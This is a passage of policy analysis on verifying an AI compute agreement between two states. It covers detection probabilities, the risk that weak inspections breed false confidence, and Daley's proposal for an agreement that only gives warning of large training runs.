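Weak checks could also do harm by reassuring people too much. In the earlier reassurance example, one clean check with a 15% detection probability raised A's estimate of the chance that B was complying from 60% to only 64%. If A's leaders treated the check as having a 60% detection probability, their estimate would rise to 79%.

The larger danger is that A stops looking elsewhere. If its intelligence agencies had a 20% chance of finding a hidden run before the agreement, adding independent inspections with a 15% chance would bring the total to 32%. If A then cut its intelligence work until that chance was only 5%, the total would be about 19%, slightly lower than before the agreement. The Institute for Progress recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring compute, which would help guard against this.

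Inspectors can reduce false confidence by stating with every clean result how likely they were to find a violation if one existed. The error estimates in Dean and Larsen's disclosures would serve this purpose. Daley suggests having a panel trusted by both sides test the methods and publish the range of uncertainty without revealing the methods. Such figures would make it harder to oversell the checks, though opponents could quote them to argue that the agreement is worthless.

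### An agreement that only gives warning

Daley's own proposal avoids some of these problems by requiring less. It resembles the duty to declare in the reference case, with the United States and China as the parties, and is meant to prevent surprise, not to limit AI.

Monitoring can be useful in such an agreement even where it fails to deter cheating, because discovering a hidden run in time still gives A the warning it wanted. In the example with 10 points of lost commitment, the break-even point for compliance is 9%. If A cares only about runs it never learns of, the break-even point falls to about 7%, because some of the additional cheating is discovered. Even by that measure, checks at 5% leave A slightly worse off than no checks.

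A violation has to be discovered early enough for the other government to respond. Large runs usually last for months, so a power meter that needs a day of readings is quick enough at a declared site. Collecting the records, settling an ambiguous alarm and getting a decision from both governments could take much longer. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious runs, and agreed responses that begin with closer inspection and could extend to suspending access to each other's markets. Even then, some advances would come without warning, because newer methods can make a model more capable without another large training run, by letting it compute for longer when answering.

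A state that is behind in AI has more to gain from warning of its rival's runs than one that is ahead. If the leader expects a lasting, decisive advantage, declaring its runs would only help its rival respond. Daley thinks the bargain is plausible only while neither side can count on keeping a lead and both would lose more in an emergency race than they could gain by hiding a run.
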